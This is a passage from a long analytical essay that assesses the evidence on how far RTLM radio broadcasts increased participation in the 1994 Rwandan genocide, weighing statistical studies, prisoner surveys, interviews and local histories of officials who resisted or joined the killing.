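Errors in the coverage map could create the appearance of a spillover where none existed. If the software wrongly showed a village as having no signal, good reception all around it would suggest that it could in fact hear RTLM, and the estimated spillover would include the effect of the village's own reception. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated how large this false spillover could be, using an engineering study that had compared the software's predictions with real signals. He obtained a coefficient of 0.16, compared with the 2.04 he had estimated for the spillover. Doubling the assumed error raised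 the false spillover only to 0.42.

A more basic reason for caution is that the commune, the terrain and the village's own reception together account for about 96 per cent of the variation in nearby reception. The spillover estimate therefore depends on the remaining 4 per cent, and an 18-percentage-point difference in nearby reception is far bigger than most of the differences Yanagizawa-Drott could observe between otherwise comparable villages.

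To get a national total, Yanagizawa-Drott used the estimated effects to predict prosecutions in every village with RTLM coverage set to zero, then added up the predictions. He repeated this 500 times, varying the effects slightly to allow for uncertainty, and scaled the result up from the sample to the country. The table gives the averages, including a small mismatch in the totals that appears in the original.

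| Prosecutions | Actual | Estimated without RTLM | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 ("militia violence") | 77,269 | 54,841 | 22,428 | 29.0% |
| Category 2 ("individual violence") | 432,557 | 404,240 | 28,317 | 6.5% |
| Both | 509,826 | 459,111 | 50,715 | 9.9% |

Direct reception accounts for about 6,000 of the extra Category 1 prosecutions, and spillover accounts for the other 16,500. Without spillover, RTLM's share of all participation would be a little under 7 per cent. Based on the standard deviation Yanagizawa-Drott reports, the total number of extra prosecutions across both categories could plausibly be between about 9,000 and 93,000, and the range for Category 2 includes zero.

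The share is also low partly because so few people could hear the station. The effect was more than 50 per cent at full coverage but only a few per cent nationally, because the signal covered less than a fifth of the average village's area. A less persuasive RTLM might therefore not have made the genocide much smaller, and a better transmitter might have made it more than slightly larger.

The calculation is based on a hypothetical Rwanda in which nobody could ever receive RTLM, so it includes the effects of nine months of broadcasts before the genocide. The appeal judges separated the periods before and after 6 April, but the estimate cannot, because the transmitters covered the same villages in both. Jamming the station in May 1994, after a month of killing, would have prevented less. Yanagizawa-Drott also assumes that the organizers would not have replaced RTLM with something else. If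 deaths had been proportional to prosecutions, the station would have caused about 50,000 deaths, but he calls that assumption speculative.

The estimate also comes from a country already at war, where officials and militias were ready to organize attacks. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a short comment on an earlier draft of the study, pointed out that such a result cannot disprove Straus's argument that the broadcasts mattered only as part of a wider setting of violence. The study and Straus could both be right, because every village in the sample shared that setting, and comparing the villages cannot show what RTLM would have achieved without it.

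Radio has changed the behaviour of armed men in at least one other conflict. *The Reach of Radio* applies a similar method to FM broadcasts that urged fighters of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, to desert. In areas that received the broadcasts, more fighters defected and fewer people died. But deciding to leave an armed group is different from deciding to join an attack on one's neighbours.

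### Who was in Category 1

The figure of 29 per cent for militia violence does not by itself show that RTLM's main effect was to draw people into the Interahamwe, because it is based on Category 1 prosecutions, which were not limited to militiamen. The category also included officials, organizers and, as Danning notes, people accused of rape or sexual torture. Yanagizawa-Drott says that at village level it usually meant members of the local militia, but his data do not identify them separately.

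Officials alone cannot account for the Category 1 prosecutions, since a sector had one conseiller and a handful of responsables, while the average village had 59 such prosecutions. Most of those suspects must have been party activists, militiamen, men who led groups of attackers, or people accused of rape. But if RTLM persuaded a conseiller to organize the killing in his sector, he and the men who took charge under him would appear in the data as "militia violence". RTLM's largest measured effect may therefore have come partly through the local leaders who are central to the rival explanation.

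Yanagizawa-Drott offers a version of this himself. Since the 1950s, researchers on political communication have argued that the media often influence people in two steps, first reaching local opinion leaders, who then persuade everyone else. On this account, RTLM convinced a small number of hardliners, who recruited others in person. He cites the perpetrators Straus interviewed, who described a core of local elites and young toughs moving from place to place and collecting men. Killers interviewed by the journalist Jean Hatzfeld remembered Interahamwe arriving by vehicle from the surrounding area to lead the bigger operations. One said the enthusiasm of these outsiders was the hardest pressure the organizers put on him and the other killers.

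The two-step reading would reconcile much of the evidence by explaining how a station that few villages could receive affected many, and why men who joined might remember the person who fetched them rather than the radio. Danning retells an example from the researcher Darryl Li, in which a militia member would spend his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to RTLM, then climb down and gather people to tell them what he had heard.

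The statistics fit this reading less well than the stories do. If a few men inspired by RTLM had recruited their neighbours on a large scale, Category 2 prosecutions should also have risen in nearby villages, since most ordinary recruits would have been prosecuted in that category. Yanagizawa-Drott found no significant spillover in Category 2 and acknowledges that this is puzzling. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

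Spillover could also appear without any recruitment. Gacaca courts tried suspects where the crime took place, not where they lived. Danning points out that militiamen who heard a name on RTLM and crossed into the next village to find the victim would have faced prosecution there. The neighbouring village would then have more Category 1 cases even if none of its own residents had joined in. A group that attacked several villages might appear in the records of each one, in which case the total of 51,000 would include some men more than once.

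Category 1 prosecutions stayed flat at low levels of reception and rose sharply once a large share of the village could receive RTLM. This pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that the station needed to reach only a handful of leaders. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that people who heard the same propaganda at the same time reinforced one another. If so, the size of the audience mattered, and a single listener would not have been enough. However, the margins of error are wide, and Thorsten Rogall's later estimates, which use rainfall, are a more direct test of how armed groups drew in civilians.

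### Reception is not the same as listening

Danning's main objection is that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could have heard RTLM, not who listened. Researchers who studied Nazi radio in Germany and independent television in Russia had subscription figures or surveys to confirm that better reception went with a larger audience. No such data exist for RTLM.

Danning argues that reception at home may be a poor measure of who listened, because people carried radios around and shared them. Men in rural Zambia and Kenya took portable sets to the fields, and Rwandans listened in bars, taxis, markets and other people's houses. Much of Rwanda's farmland is on slopes, where a farmer might pick up a signal that did not reach his house in the valley. Hard times in the early 1990s probably led people to look for work further from home. Danning also cites Charles Mironko, who interviewed 100 perpetrators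 and found that many had not listened to RTLM themselves but had heard its messages from others.

These are good reasons to doubt the size of the estimate, but most suggest it is too small. If people in villages without a signal heard RTLM anyway, the two groups of villages differed less in exposure than the map implies, and comparing them would understate the broadcasts' effect. Listening habits could explain a false positive only if they varied with both the terrain and the violence. Danning suggests, as one possibility, that terrain influenced whether families settled on hillsides or in valleys, but he has no evidence that this distorted the results.

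He is also wrong to find it suspicious that 34 per cent of households owned a radio when only about 20 per cent of the population could receive RTLM. The ownership figure comes from the 1991 census, two years before RTLM existed. People had bought their radios to listen to other stations, above all Radio Rwanda, which could be heard almost everywhere.

Danning then tested whether a village's RTLM reception helps to predict its prosecutions. He divided the villages at random into four groups, estimated Yanagizawa-Drott's equation on three, and used it to predict prosecutions in the fourth. He repeated this with a hundred different divisions. His score is the chance of correctly predicting which of two villages had more prosecutions, so guessing would score 0.5.

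| Prosecutions | With RTLM reception | Without RTLM reception |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Category 1 | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| Category 2 | 0.641 | 0.635 |

Adding RTLM made no meaningful difference. Danning infers that something is wrong, most likely that reception is a poor guide to listening.

But a real effect can be too small to be useful for prediction. Coverage typically differs by 12 percentage points between two villages in the same commune. On Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates, if the one with worse coverage had 389 prosecutions, the sample average, the other would have about 412. Other differences between villages were far larger, with a standard deviation of 329 prosecutions, so knowing which village had the better signal would rarely change a guess about which had more cases. In Yanagizawa-Drott's tables, adding RTLM coverage to an equation that already includes the other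 variables leaves the share of variation explained at 65 per cent, to the nearest whole number.

Danning's test is a better argument against the popular image of RTLM. If the station had been the main reason ordinary people killed, participation should have been highest where its signal reached, and it was not.

Danning wrote the article while working for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), an American group that campaigns for free speech, and a grant from the John Templeton Foundation paid for his position. In a summary published by FIRE, he used the result to cast doubt on the claim that hate speech turns ordinary people violent, while accepting that it does not prove RTLM had no effect. His employer has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Yanagizawa-Drott gave him the original data and code, and Danning published his own, so others can check the calculation.

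### How far did RTLM's signal reach?

The study's method depends on its map of radio coverage, but sources disagree about how powerful the transmitters were. In Yanagizawa-Drott's map, the transmitter on Mount Muhe has ten times the power of the one in Kigali. Straus cites a Rwandan radio technician who told the tribunal that the Mount Muhe transmitter was the less powerful of the two and served only part of the west, while the 100-watt transmitter in Kigali reached the capital and a few areas to the south and east.

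In open country, a transmitter with a tenth of the power delivers an equally strong signal only about a third as far away. If the technician was right, many villages in the north-west that count as covered in the study had no usable signal. Random errors of this kind would make RTLM's effect look smaller than it was. The effect of errors concentrated around one transmitter is harder to predict, although comparing villages within communes should limit the bias.

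The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda's judgment in *Prosecutor v. Serugendo* (2006) supports the basic account that RTLM had two transmitter sites. Joseph Serugendo advised RTLM on technical matters, ran the maintenance section at Radio Rwanda and sat on the national committee of the Interahamwe. He pleaded guilty to incitement and persecution. RPF forces destroyed the Kigali transmitter around 4 July 1994, which took RTLM off the air. Serugendo's technicians then moved their salvaged equipment to Mount Muhe, where a transmitter was already in place, and resumed broadcasting from a makeshift studio. The judgment does not give the power of either transmitter.

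The University of Leeds instead says, probably wrongly, that Radio Rwanda's own network relayed RTLM to every part of the country. If that were true, the two stations would have had the same coverage and Yanagizawa-Drott's map of RTLM would be meaningless. But the technician and the information office both described a separate system of two transmitters, and a meaningless map would be unlikely to correlate with both prosecutions and child mortality.

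### An earlier start, but perhaps no more participants

Hollie Nyseth Nzitatira, a sociologist who used to publish as Nyseth Brehm, examined levels of killing by commune in *Subnational determinants of killing in Rwanda* (2017). Danning reports that she found no significant link with RTLM coverage, even after allowing for radio ownership. Her earlier doctoral research had found that killing started sooner in communes with better coverage.

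Her result for levels of killing does not directly contradict Yanagizawa-Drott's. *Subnational Determinants Of Killing In Rwanda* compares 142 communes, and commune averages hide the differences between neighbouring villages on which his method relies. Comparing communes also brings back the problem that the main transmitter stood in a region with few Tutsi, which could mask an effect of radio. The two outcomes differ as well, since the number of people killed in a commune need not rise and fall with the number prosecuted.

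Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) pose a more serious challenge in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*. They used new data on RTLM's coverage and what they consider more accurate measures of participation. They found no significant association between coverage and participation, and the result held up when they varied the model. They did find that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage, and they suggest that RTLM helped bring together the critical mass of people needed to start the killing in a given place.

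This resembles the two-step reading, but with a different second step. RTLM would have helped a core of willing men start sooner, and other forces would eventually have drawn in just as many people in places its signal did not reach. Even if the number of attackers ended up the same, a few days' delay could matter a great deal to someone trying to escape.

RTLM may still have affected participation despite the new result. Yanagizawa-Drott's confidence interval for total prosecutions nearly included zero, so modest corrections to the map or the court data could make his result insignificant without ruling out a moderate effect. But the 2024 study should lower confidence in the figure of 51,000. That figure is fragile because it depends on one map and one set of prosecution records, especially when the power of the main transmitter is in dispute.

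The evidence on when killing began is also hard to interpret, because both transmitters stood where it was likely to start early anyway, one in the capital and the other in the hardliners' political base. Straus compared the dates on which killing began in about two thirds of the communes with four possible maps of RTLM's reach. The first, based on the technician's testimony, covered mainly places where the violence started earliest, but it started just as early in many places outside that area. The second covered the whole country. If RTLM had reached everywhere and set off the killing, the violence should have begun everywhere at once, but it did not. The third, limited to Kigali and its surroundings, included places where killing started early, places where it started late and places in between. The fourth assumed that reception was best in flat, low-lying areas, but the highest and most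 mountainous prefectures were among the first where killing began.

Straus reached much the same conclusion in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) as in his earlier work. He rejected the belief that radio was the main driver of the genocide or of participation in it, and called its effects marginal and conditional. He argued that RTLM prompted certain attacks, mostly in and around Kigali, emboldened hardliners and reinforced recruitment in person. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is fairly close to this view, since attributing 10 per cent of participation to RTLM leaves 90 per cent to other causes. They differ more over whether the 10 per cent figure is believable, given that most convicted killers in Straus's 2002 survey did not consider the station their main reason for joining in.

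## What convicted perpetrators said about radio: the Straus study

In 2002, Scott Straus, a political scientist who had reported from the region as a journalist, surveyed 210 men in Rwandan prisons who had confessed to taking part in the genocide. He wanted to learn how individual men came to join the attacks. About 85 per cent of those who answered his question about radio said it had not led them to join, and most said someone had recruited them in person.

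When Straus began his research, writers on Rwanda had blamed the killing on hatred, poverty, desire for land, a habit of obedience and radio propaganda. They mostly inferred what individuals were thinking from the country's history. Straus recalled in *Studying Perpetrators* (2017) that hardly anyone had systematically collected evidence to test these ideas. In *The Order of Genocide* (2006), he argued that the civil war, the power of the state and the classification of everyone by ethnicity explained the killing better than mass hatred did.

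### Choosing whom to interview

In 2000 Rwanda held 109,499 people on genocide charges. Straus limited his survey to prisoners who had pleaded guilty, from the roughly 6,000 whom courts had sentenced by 2002. Sentenced men had less reason to lie than those awaiting trial, and Straus could check their stories against a public record. Men who denied everything had been no help in the pilot interviews, because the questions were about how the attacks happened. Another early interview went nowhere after Straus nervously blurted out, "So why did you kill someone?"

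Prison officials and influential inmates in Rwanda often decided whom a foreign visitor met, so Straus asked each prison for a list and chose whom to interview himself. In 10 of the 15 prisons, he chose men using computer-generated random numbers. In four others he took every second man on the list, and in one he interviewed all six who qualified. He spoke to each man in a private office, with a Rwandan research assistant.

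Straus had something close to a random sample of men who had confessed and been sentenced, but he expected them to be less violent, on average, than perpetrators as a whole. Many of the worst killers had never returned from exile in Congo or had died fighting there. Others had apparently died in revenge killings after their return, and some leaders were awaiting trial at the ICTR. Hardened killers also seemed less willing to plead guilty. The sample also included no soldiers who had been on active duty in 1994 and no women, few of whom had confessed and been convicted by the time of the study.

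The convicted perpetrators resembled the rest of the population in education, marriage and number of children, although Straus says he had expected to meet monsters, men with racist theories about Tutsi origins who had received their machetes weeks in advance. *Review of Straus, The Order of Genocide* (2007) reports that most were in their thirties, which Straus attributes to organizers recruiting by household. Their ages are useful evidence because prisoners have little reason to lie about them. If a radio station had simply stirred up its most excitable listeners, one would expect more teenagers and men in their early twenties. But some of the youngest and most violent militiamen may have died or stayed in Congo.

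### What the men said

Straus asked the men directly whether the radio had led them to take part in the attacks. Of the 176 with a recorded answer, 15 per cent, or about 26 men, said yes. With a sample of that size, the margin of error puts the share between about 10 and 20 per cent. The question was about radio in general, so a man thinking of Radio Rwanda could also have said yes.

Straus also asked each man for the most important reason he had taken part and the most important reason the genocide had happened. Nobody named radio in answer to either question. Some men evidently thought radio had helped to bring them into the attacks but did not consider it the main reason, so the result does not show that radio had no influence.

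About 52 per cent of the 157 men who answered a question about radio ownership said they had owned one, well above the 34 per cent of households in the 1991 census for the communes Yanagizawa-Drott studied. The difference might mean that radio owners were more likely to take part in the violence, or only that men of working age were more likely than other people to own radios. Straus had no comparable survey of men who had not taken part.

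The men most often said they had joined after an official, another prominent person or a group of violent men approached them directly. Recruiters went from house to house or found men at markets, in bars and at meetings that officials had called. They wanted help with hunting for Tutsi, or with roadblocks and other kinds of "self-defence". Human Rights Watch also found that conseillers and their subordinates signed men up house by house, which independently supports this part of the testimony.

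The men's reasons for going along were more varied and included threats and pressure from other Hutu, obedience, fear of the war, revenge, anger, loot, land and personal quarrels. According to the *Review of Straus, The Order of Genocide*, most participants were moved more by fear of violence from other Hutu, while the threat from the RPF and the president's assassination weighed heavily with local instigators. A leader who believed he was fighting a war could therefore have led attackers who were mainly afraid of him.

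Straus pressed the men on how they could have killed neighbours, relatives and sometimes mentors. Some replied that the Tutsi were the enemy, that this was the law and that they had instructions. Others said they had stopped thinking, or that the devil had seized them. The first reply was so common that Straus took the title of his book from it.

Men who said the radio had not influenced them told Straus the broadcasts were intended for the authorities. Those who said it had influenced them remembered broadcasts that told them what the authorities wanted, repeated what officials were saying in person and identified the Tutsi as the enemy. Both groups associated radio with the government.

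### The broadcasts that survive

Straus supplemented the prisoners' accounts by comparing four possible maps of RTLM's reach with the dates when killing began. The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that the station set off the genocide nationwide, but it is a poor test of a smaller effect because none of the maps came from measured reception. The map that assumed mountains blocked the signal has another problem, because the mountainous north-west, where killing started early, had its own transmitter.

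Straus then considered the attacks that followed the broadcast of a name or a place. The judgment in the Media Case lists about ten. Straus argued that even if the real number were 20 times as high, 200 attacks would be a tiny part of a genocide that killed at least half a million people. This is somewhat misleading because it compares attacks with deaths. One attack, on Kigali's Islamic Cultural Centre, killed almost all of the several hundred people inside. Two hundred attacks on that scale would have killed tens of thousands, although most of the known cases involved one person or a single carload of people.

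To study the content of the broadcasts, Straus used the tribunal's transcripts of 34 programmes, which filled 973 pages and covered about 2,070 minutes of airtime. He counted calls to be vigilant, to fight or kill, and to defend the nation or oneself, as well as the words "exterminate" and *inyenzi*. In the period up to 7 May, when most of the killing took place, he found hateful and inciting messages, but not an overwhelming number. They became more frequent and more virulent afterwards.

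Most of the broadcasts from the genocide quoted in the tribunal's judgment also date from 13 May or later. Mary Kimani, who analysed 72 transcripts, likewise concluded that RTLM became more extreme as the government lost ground to the rebels. By mid-May most of the Tutsi victims were already dead, so these later broadcasts cannot have caused most of the killings.

The incomplete record for April weakens this argument. Only four of Straus's 34 transcripts date from between 6 April and 7 May, the most important month. At the average length, that is about four hours of airtime. Another eleven transcripts have no date, and the pattern could look quite different if several of them came from April. Straus acknowledged that RTLM might have aired more virulent programmes in April that nobody recorded or that have since disappeared.

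Richards and colleagues criticize him for using only translated transcripts and for not justifying his selection well enough. Later researchers have had more material. Olov Simonsson's 2019 doctoral thesis drew on 305 documents, just over half of them in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. But large parts of the record are still missing. The transcripts McDoom used in his 2012 study covered 55 of the 361 days on which RTLM broadcast.

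Counting words can also miss what listeners understood. Li (2004) explains in *Echoes of violence* that the announcers called killing "work" and machetes "tools", terms familiar from umuganda. A missionary who spoke fluent Kinyarwanda remembered the station asking listeners every morning whether they had started work yet. Straus did not count the word "work". His results are therefore good evidence that the most explicit surviving broadcasts came too late to drive the killing, but weak evidence that RTLM was restrained in April.

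### The men who said the radio had incited them

One of Straus's results complicates his case. The men who said the radio had incited them had committed more violence than the others and were more likely to have led the killing. The connection remained after he controlled for radio ownership, listening to RTLM, and the men's motives, which he ranked from intimidation to material gain to wartime anger.

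Younger men, men who owned a radio and men who listened to RTLM were each more likely to say that the radio had incited them. When Straus analysed the three characteristics together, age and listening still made a difference, but ownership did not. RTLM listeners were also more likely than other prisoners to hold negative, racial views of Tutsi.

When Straus controlled for incitement, listening to RTLM was not significantly associated with the level of violence. This result does not rule out that the station contributed to the violence, because if RTLM made its listeners more violent by inciting them, the measure of incitement would already have captured that effect.

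The direction of cause is hard to establish. RTLM may have turned some listeners into killers or made killers more zealous, but men who already hated Tutsi may have preferred RTLM because it matched their views. Straus raises the second possibility and adds that the men who said the radio had incited them may already have been the most inclined to violence. Leaders may also have listened because of their role, since a man running a roadblock had practical reasons to follow the news and find out what the authorities wanted. And a man who had killed several people had more to explain in an interview than one who had stood at the back of a crowd, so he may have been more willing to blame a broadcast.

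A survey taken once, eight years after the events, cannot separate these explanations. Straus would have needed to know what the men believed before RTLM went on air in 1993, or to compare them with similar men who could not receive it. The number of cases is also small, since only about 26 men said yes to the question about radio. He concluded that RTLM plausibly reinforced racial attitudes and spurred on some of the most violent perpetrators, and the data do not seem to support a much stronger conclusion.

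If the connection holds for perpetrators in general, the 15 per cent figure is probably too low, because the sample has too few of the men most likely to say that radio had incited them. Radio could also have had a larger effect on the number of deaths than on the number of participants, since a small group of zealous killers seems to have done much of the killing.

### Broadcasts retold by other people

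Straus asked men whether the radio had led them to take part, which they could answer reliably only if they knew when they were responding to it. Other interviewers found that it was often unclear whether men had been responding to the radio. Many of Charles Mironko's interviewees had picked up RTLM's messages second-hand. According to Straus, Mironko concluded that the media had some effect but could not alone explain the mobilization of civilians.

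Darryl Li spent three months in Rwanda in the summer of 2000 and interviewed about 30 prisoners who had pleaded guilty and about 60 farmers. He found a more attentive audience than Mironko did. One prisoner told him that any farmer who claimed not to have listened to RTLM was lying, and Li believed that the station reached more or less the whole country from early 1994. His belief is hard to reconcile with the technician's testimony or Yanagizawa-Drott's map, but it fits better with the way people shared radios and passed on the news.

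Li describes how people who passed on a broadcast could change it. One militiaman listened on the roof of his shop and then gathered his neighbours, probably choosing what to repeat and how to put it. Georges Ruggiu, a Belgian announcer, broadcast in French, which most farmers could not follow. A woman in detention on genocide charges told Li that burgomasters and educated people explained his programmes to the others. Farmers who relied on a burgomaster's explanation would have received the broadcast and his account of it as one message.

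A message could change completely when people retold it. Li repeats a story from the journalist Philip Gourevitch in which a prominent Hutu extremist took pity on some Tutsi children at a roadblock. He asked the militiaman harassing them whether he listened to the radio, and said the French would stop arming their side unless it stopped killing children. Whether or not the extremist had heard any such broadcast, he expected the militiaman to respect an order that seemed to come from the radio.

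Radio also helped men who had already joined to organize themselves. A survivor told Li that local Hutu would meet at a government office and spend the day on patrols and searches. Sometimes as many as a hundred of them listened to RTLM together outdoors and used what they heard to plan the next day. RTLM may not have recruited anyone in such a place, because the men already had somewhere to report, but it could have made them more effective at finding victims.

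RTLM may also have added to the pressure between neighbours. In a roadblock interview on 29 May, Kantano Habimana asked a man which of the station's announcers he knew, and remarked that people who could not name any did not like the station. Li thinks such tactics probably pushed people to listen, or at least to hide their opposition. A mason Li interviewed recalled people who were against RTLM but lacked the strength to say so in public. If the station made dissent look dangerous, it could have contributed to some of the fear of other Hutu that Straus's respondents described.

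Li argued that radio implicated its listeners in the genocide without controlling them. Listeners debated broadcasts, compared stations and often doubted what they heard. Li acknowledged that he spoke no Kinyarwanda, worked through interpreters and had too little time to win people's trust. His interviews are persuasive evidence of how a broadcast could reach people who had not heard it, but they do not show how many men joined in as a result.

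### How far to trust the prisoners

A prisoner has reason to claim that an official forced him to kill, because he can then present himself as another victim of the people who organized the genocide. Saying that RTLM had persuaded him would come closer to admitting that he had wanted Tutsi dead. A prisoner trying to make himself look better would therefore play down the radio and emphasize the official who came to his door, which is the pattern Straus found.

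Self-interest probably led the prisoners to exaggerate how little choice they had, but it is less likely to explain why so few of them mentioned the radio. The radio was also a convenient excuse in 2002, when the founders of RTLM were on trial for inciting the genocide. If the prisoners had been looking for someone else to blame, more of them might have blamed the station.

Straus considers the prisoners' answers about their motives, their crimes and their earlier relations with Tutsi among the most open to distortion. He trusted the men more on details such as the number of people in an attack, as long as he did not ask for names. Interviewing in many prisons reduced the risk that one prison's inmates had agreed on a story, but he did not think such precautions were foolproof. Survivors and bystanders were also imperfect sources, because survivors had often been in hiding during the attacks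 and bystanders relied on hearsay.

Other researchers have heard similar accounts. Many of the former perpetrators Emilie Caspar interviewed in Rwanda and Cambodia said they had simply followed orders, although some also mentioned coercion, fear for their lives and hateful propaganda. This agreement is some evidence that Straus's results were not peculiar to his sample. But former killers in both countries have the same reason to say they were obeying orders, so the doubt about motive remains.

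Even an honest respondent could be wrong about what had influenced him. A man who joined because he feared the rebels may have learned of their advance from a broadcast, yet he would accurately have given fear as his main reason. If RTLM influenced officials who then recruited others, a recruit would remember only the official who fetched him. But that official may equally have been following orders from his superiors, in which case he would have come whether or not he owned a radio. The interviews cannot show how often either happened.

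Another limitation is that Straus interviewed only men who had taken part. His university's ethics board did not permit a systematic survey of non-perpetrators, and in 2002 it was hard to be sure that a man outside prison had not killed anyone. Straus instead compared the prisoners with census data. This showed that they were fairly ordinary but, as he acknowledges, could not show why they had joined when other men had not. If 15 per cent of the men who stayed at home had also felt that the radio was urging them to attack, the figure for the prisoners would not help explain who joined.

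Straus replies to most of these objections that no single source can settle the question, so he compared several imperfect ones. This is a good reply to people who believe RTLM drove most of the killing, because the sources have different weaknesses. A prisoner's wish to excuse himself, for example, cannot have altered the dates on which killing began or the number of villages within range of a transmitter. If radio had been the main cause of participation, it would be surprising for all of this evidence to point the other way.

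The study is weaker evidence against the view that radio had a moderate effect. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* Straus calls the effects "marginal", but none of his tests could distinguish an effect on 2 per cent of participants from one on 10 per cent (roughly Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate) or 15 per cent. Measuring an effect of that size would have required a comparison like Yanagizawa-Drott's.

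Straus also limits his claim to RTLM's effect during the genocide. He did not try to measure the effect of Radio Rwanda, or how months of propaganda had shaped what people believed before April 1994. He stresses that a small effect does not excuse the journalists. In his later essay, he admits that something in the men's stories still does not make sense to him. Fear and pressure might explain why a man joined a group the first time, but many went out again on other days, and some killed children. He nevertheless believes that anyone who wants to know how recruitment worked has to talk to the recruits.

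Straus does think radio helped decide who held power locally. Hardliners and moderates competed for control in many communities after the president's death, and he thinks RTLM's belligerent tone made the hardliners appear to be winning. Interviews with ordinary recruits would mostly miss this influence, because the man who changed his mind after listening to the radio might have been the conseiller rather than a recruit.

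## When officials resisted, joined or were replaced: six communities

Most of the prisoners Straus interviewed said that someone, often an official, had recruited them in person. Local histories can help check that testimony, because some officials tried for days or weeks to prevent the killing before they gave in or lost their posts. If officials mattered as much as the prisoners said, large-scale killing should have begun only after these officials changed sides, and in several places it did. But soldiers, militias or raiders from neighbouring communes were usually closing in at the same time, so it is hard to tell who set off the killing.

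Four of the six communities are cells where McDoom did fieldwork in 2002 and 2003, two in the northern prefecture of Ruhengeri and two in Butare, in the south. He identifies each cell only by the name of its commune. In each region he chose one cell where a large share of the resident Tutsi had died within its boundaries and one where few had. He interviewed survivors, prisoners, bystanders and former officials, and took his figures from the gacaca committees on the hills and in the prisons. The other two, Taba and Giti, are whole communes. Taba is known from the trial of its burgomaster, Jean-Paul Akayesu, and Giti from a long argument over whether a genocide took place there.

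### Nkuli and Kinigi: officials who needed no persuading

Sixty Tutsi lived in the Nkuli cell, close to the front line of the civil war, and only seven survived the genocide. The authorities arrested two Tutsi men there as suspected rebel accomplices in 1992, and most of the other men fled. In 1993, after the RPF broke a ceasefire, soldiers and villagers burned a Tutsi family of seven alive in the next cell. On 7 April 1994, as soon as news of the president's death arrived, the conseiller led attacks on the Tutsi who remained. The captain of the army camp next door and a businessman who was a regional leader of the CDR helped him. Within two days they had killed nearly all of the 53 Tutsi from the cell who died, seven of them inside the camp.

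Kinigi's 35 Tutsi residents were all gone by July 1991. In October 1990 the government staged a fake rebel attack on Kigali and used it to justify about 8,000 arrests. Kinigi's burgomaster ordered arrests too, and villagers from a neighbouring sector seized three members of one Tutsi family. After the RPF raided the prison in Ruhengeri in January 1991, people from the same sector killed the head of that family. Soldiers killed two more men in February, and villagers killed another soon afterwards. The women and children fled. Eight of the 35 died. The RPF occupied the cell on 7 April 1994, so its calm that month was not due to restraint by officials.

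The northern cells also show that a count of participants can be misleading. The gacaca committees accused few residents of violent crimes there: between nine and eleven in Nkuli, about 5 per cent of the adult Hutu men, and one or two people in Kinigi. The shares were far higher in the southern cells, at 17 per cent in Maraba and 24 per cent in Shyanda, although hostility to Tutsi had been weaker there before the genocide. Soldiers and other outsiders did much of the killing in Nkuli, where the committee accused 24 people from elsewhere, and no Tutsi remained in Kinigi.

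Either the officials or the war could explain the killing in the north equally well. Officials led the violence in both places, but the front was also close, soldiers were at hand, and residents already suspected their Tutsi neighbours of helping the rebels. Butare is a better test of whether killing followed the officials, because the war was far away and the most senior official opposed the killing.

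### The dismissal of Butare's prefect

About 140,000 Tutsi lived in Butare, more than in any other prefecture. Its prefect, Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, was a Tutsi and a former university professor. According to Human Rights Watch, he summoned his burgomasters on 10 April and told them that they were responsible for keeping order. The next day he stayed away from a meeting of prefects with the new government. On 12 April the army's general staff forbade him to authorize anyone to leave the country, but hours later he had travel papers issued to Rwandans who were trying to escape with foreign nuns.

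For a week most of Prefect Habyalimana's subordinates supported him. Hutu and Tutsi guarded roadblocks together, and by the morning of 15 April there had still been no massacre as large as those elsewhere. But Habyalimana did not control the army, and soldiers had been killing Tutsi in Butare town since 7 April. He also could not stop raiders from Gikongoro, the prefecture to the west, where officers and officials were encouraging the attacks. On 15 April attackers began killing the roughly 20,000 people who had taken refuge at Cyahinda church, in the border commune of Nyakizu. The head of that commune was the only burgomaster who had opposed the prefect from the start.

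On the evening of 17 April, Radio Rwanda announced that Habyalimana was no longer prefect. The interim president, Théodore Sindikubwabo, toured three of the affected communes the next day. On 19 April he came to Butare town to install a new prefect, Sylvain Nsabimana, an agronomist with little political experience. Sindikubwabo told the audience, which included most of the prefecture's burgomasters, that people who only watched should step aside for those who wanted to "work", a euphemism for killing that RTLM also used. He added that whoever was responsible for getting rid of such people should do it quickly, and that he would be observing how the authorities behaved.

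The burgomaster of Huye asked what he should say to residents who wanted to start trouble. Justin Mugenzi, a minister, replied that if the population got angry, it should be allowed to do what it wanted. The burgomaster reportedly decided then to stop resisting. That same morning, the army ordered Major Cyriaque Habyarabatuma, the police commander who had done most to protect Tutsi, to the front in Kigali.

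The last line of a participant's notes from the new prefect's first security meeting, on 20 April, reads "All on Friday except Mbazi". The line does not specify what was to happen, but on Friday 22 April attackers struck most of the communes that had so far been quiet, and they reached Mbazi the following Monday. If the line was a timetable for the attacks, as Human Rights Watch implies, it is very direct evidence that officials coordinated them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Workers Who Want to Work for Their Country*, the authorities killed more than half of Butare's Tutsi in two weeks.

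Killing in Butare had spread well beyond the western border by 17 April, so the dismissal did not start it. The dismissal most clearly affected the burgomasters in the centre and north of the prefecture who were still resisting.

### Maraba: a burgomaster who changed sides early

Jean-Marie Vianney Habineza, the burgomaster of Maraba, at first defended the commune. He led Hutu and Tutsi to its boundary with Gikongoro to fight off raiders. When some raiders got close to Simbi church, where thousands of Tutsi were sheltering, he fired his pistol to scare them away. The raiders had vehicles, fuel for burning houses and the backing of men with guns, and he asked the prefecture for help.

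On 15 April the prefecture sent gendarmes, the public prosecutor and a sub-prefect. They arrested an assistant burgomaster for encouraging the attacks, but soon afterward Habineza stopped resisting. Some residents believed that one of the visitors had persuaded him in private. Habineza tried to move the Tutsi from the church to a more exposed camp. When the priests objected, he took away a group of mostly girls and young women, and nobody heard from them again. Ordinary people noticed the change in him, and traders stopped selling beer to the refugees.

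By the afternoon of 17 April, a double row of armed men surrounded the church, and Habineza was there with a pistol and his communal police. The attack began at about nine the next morning. Eight soldiers directed it, with help from the communal police, and over three days the attackers killed most of the 3,000 to 5,000 people inside. One survivor said some killers behaved like madmen, but the authorities had forced many others to take part.

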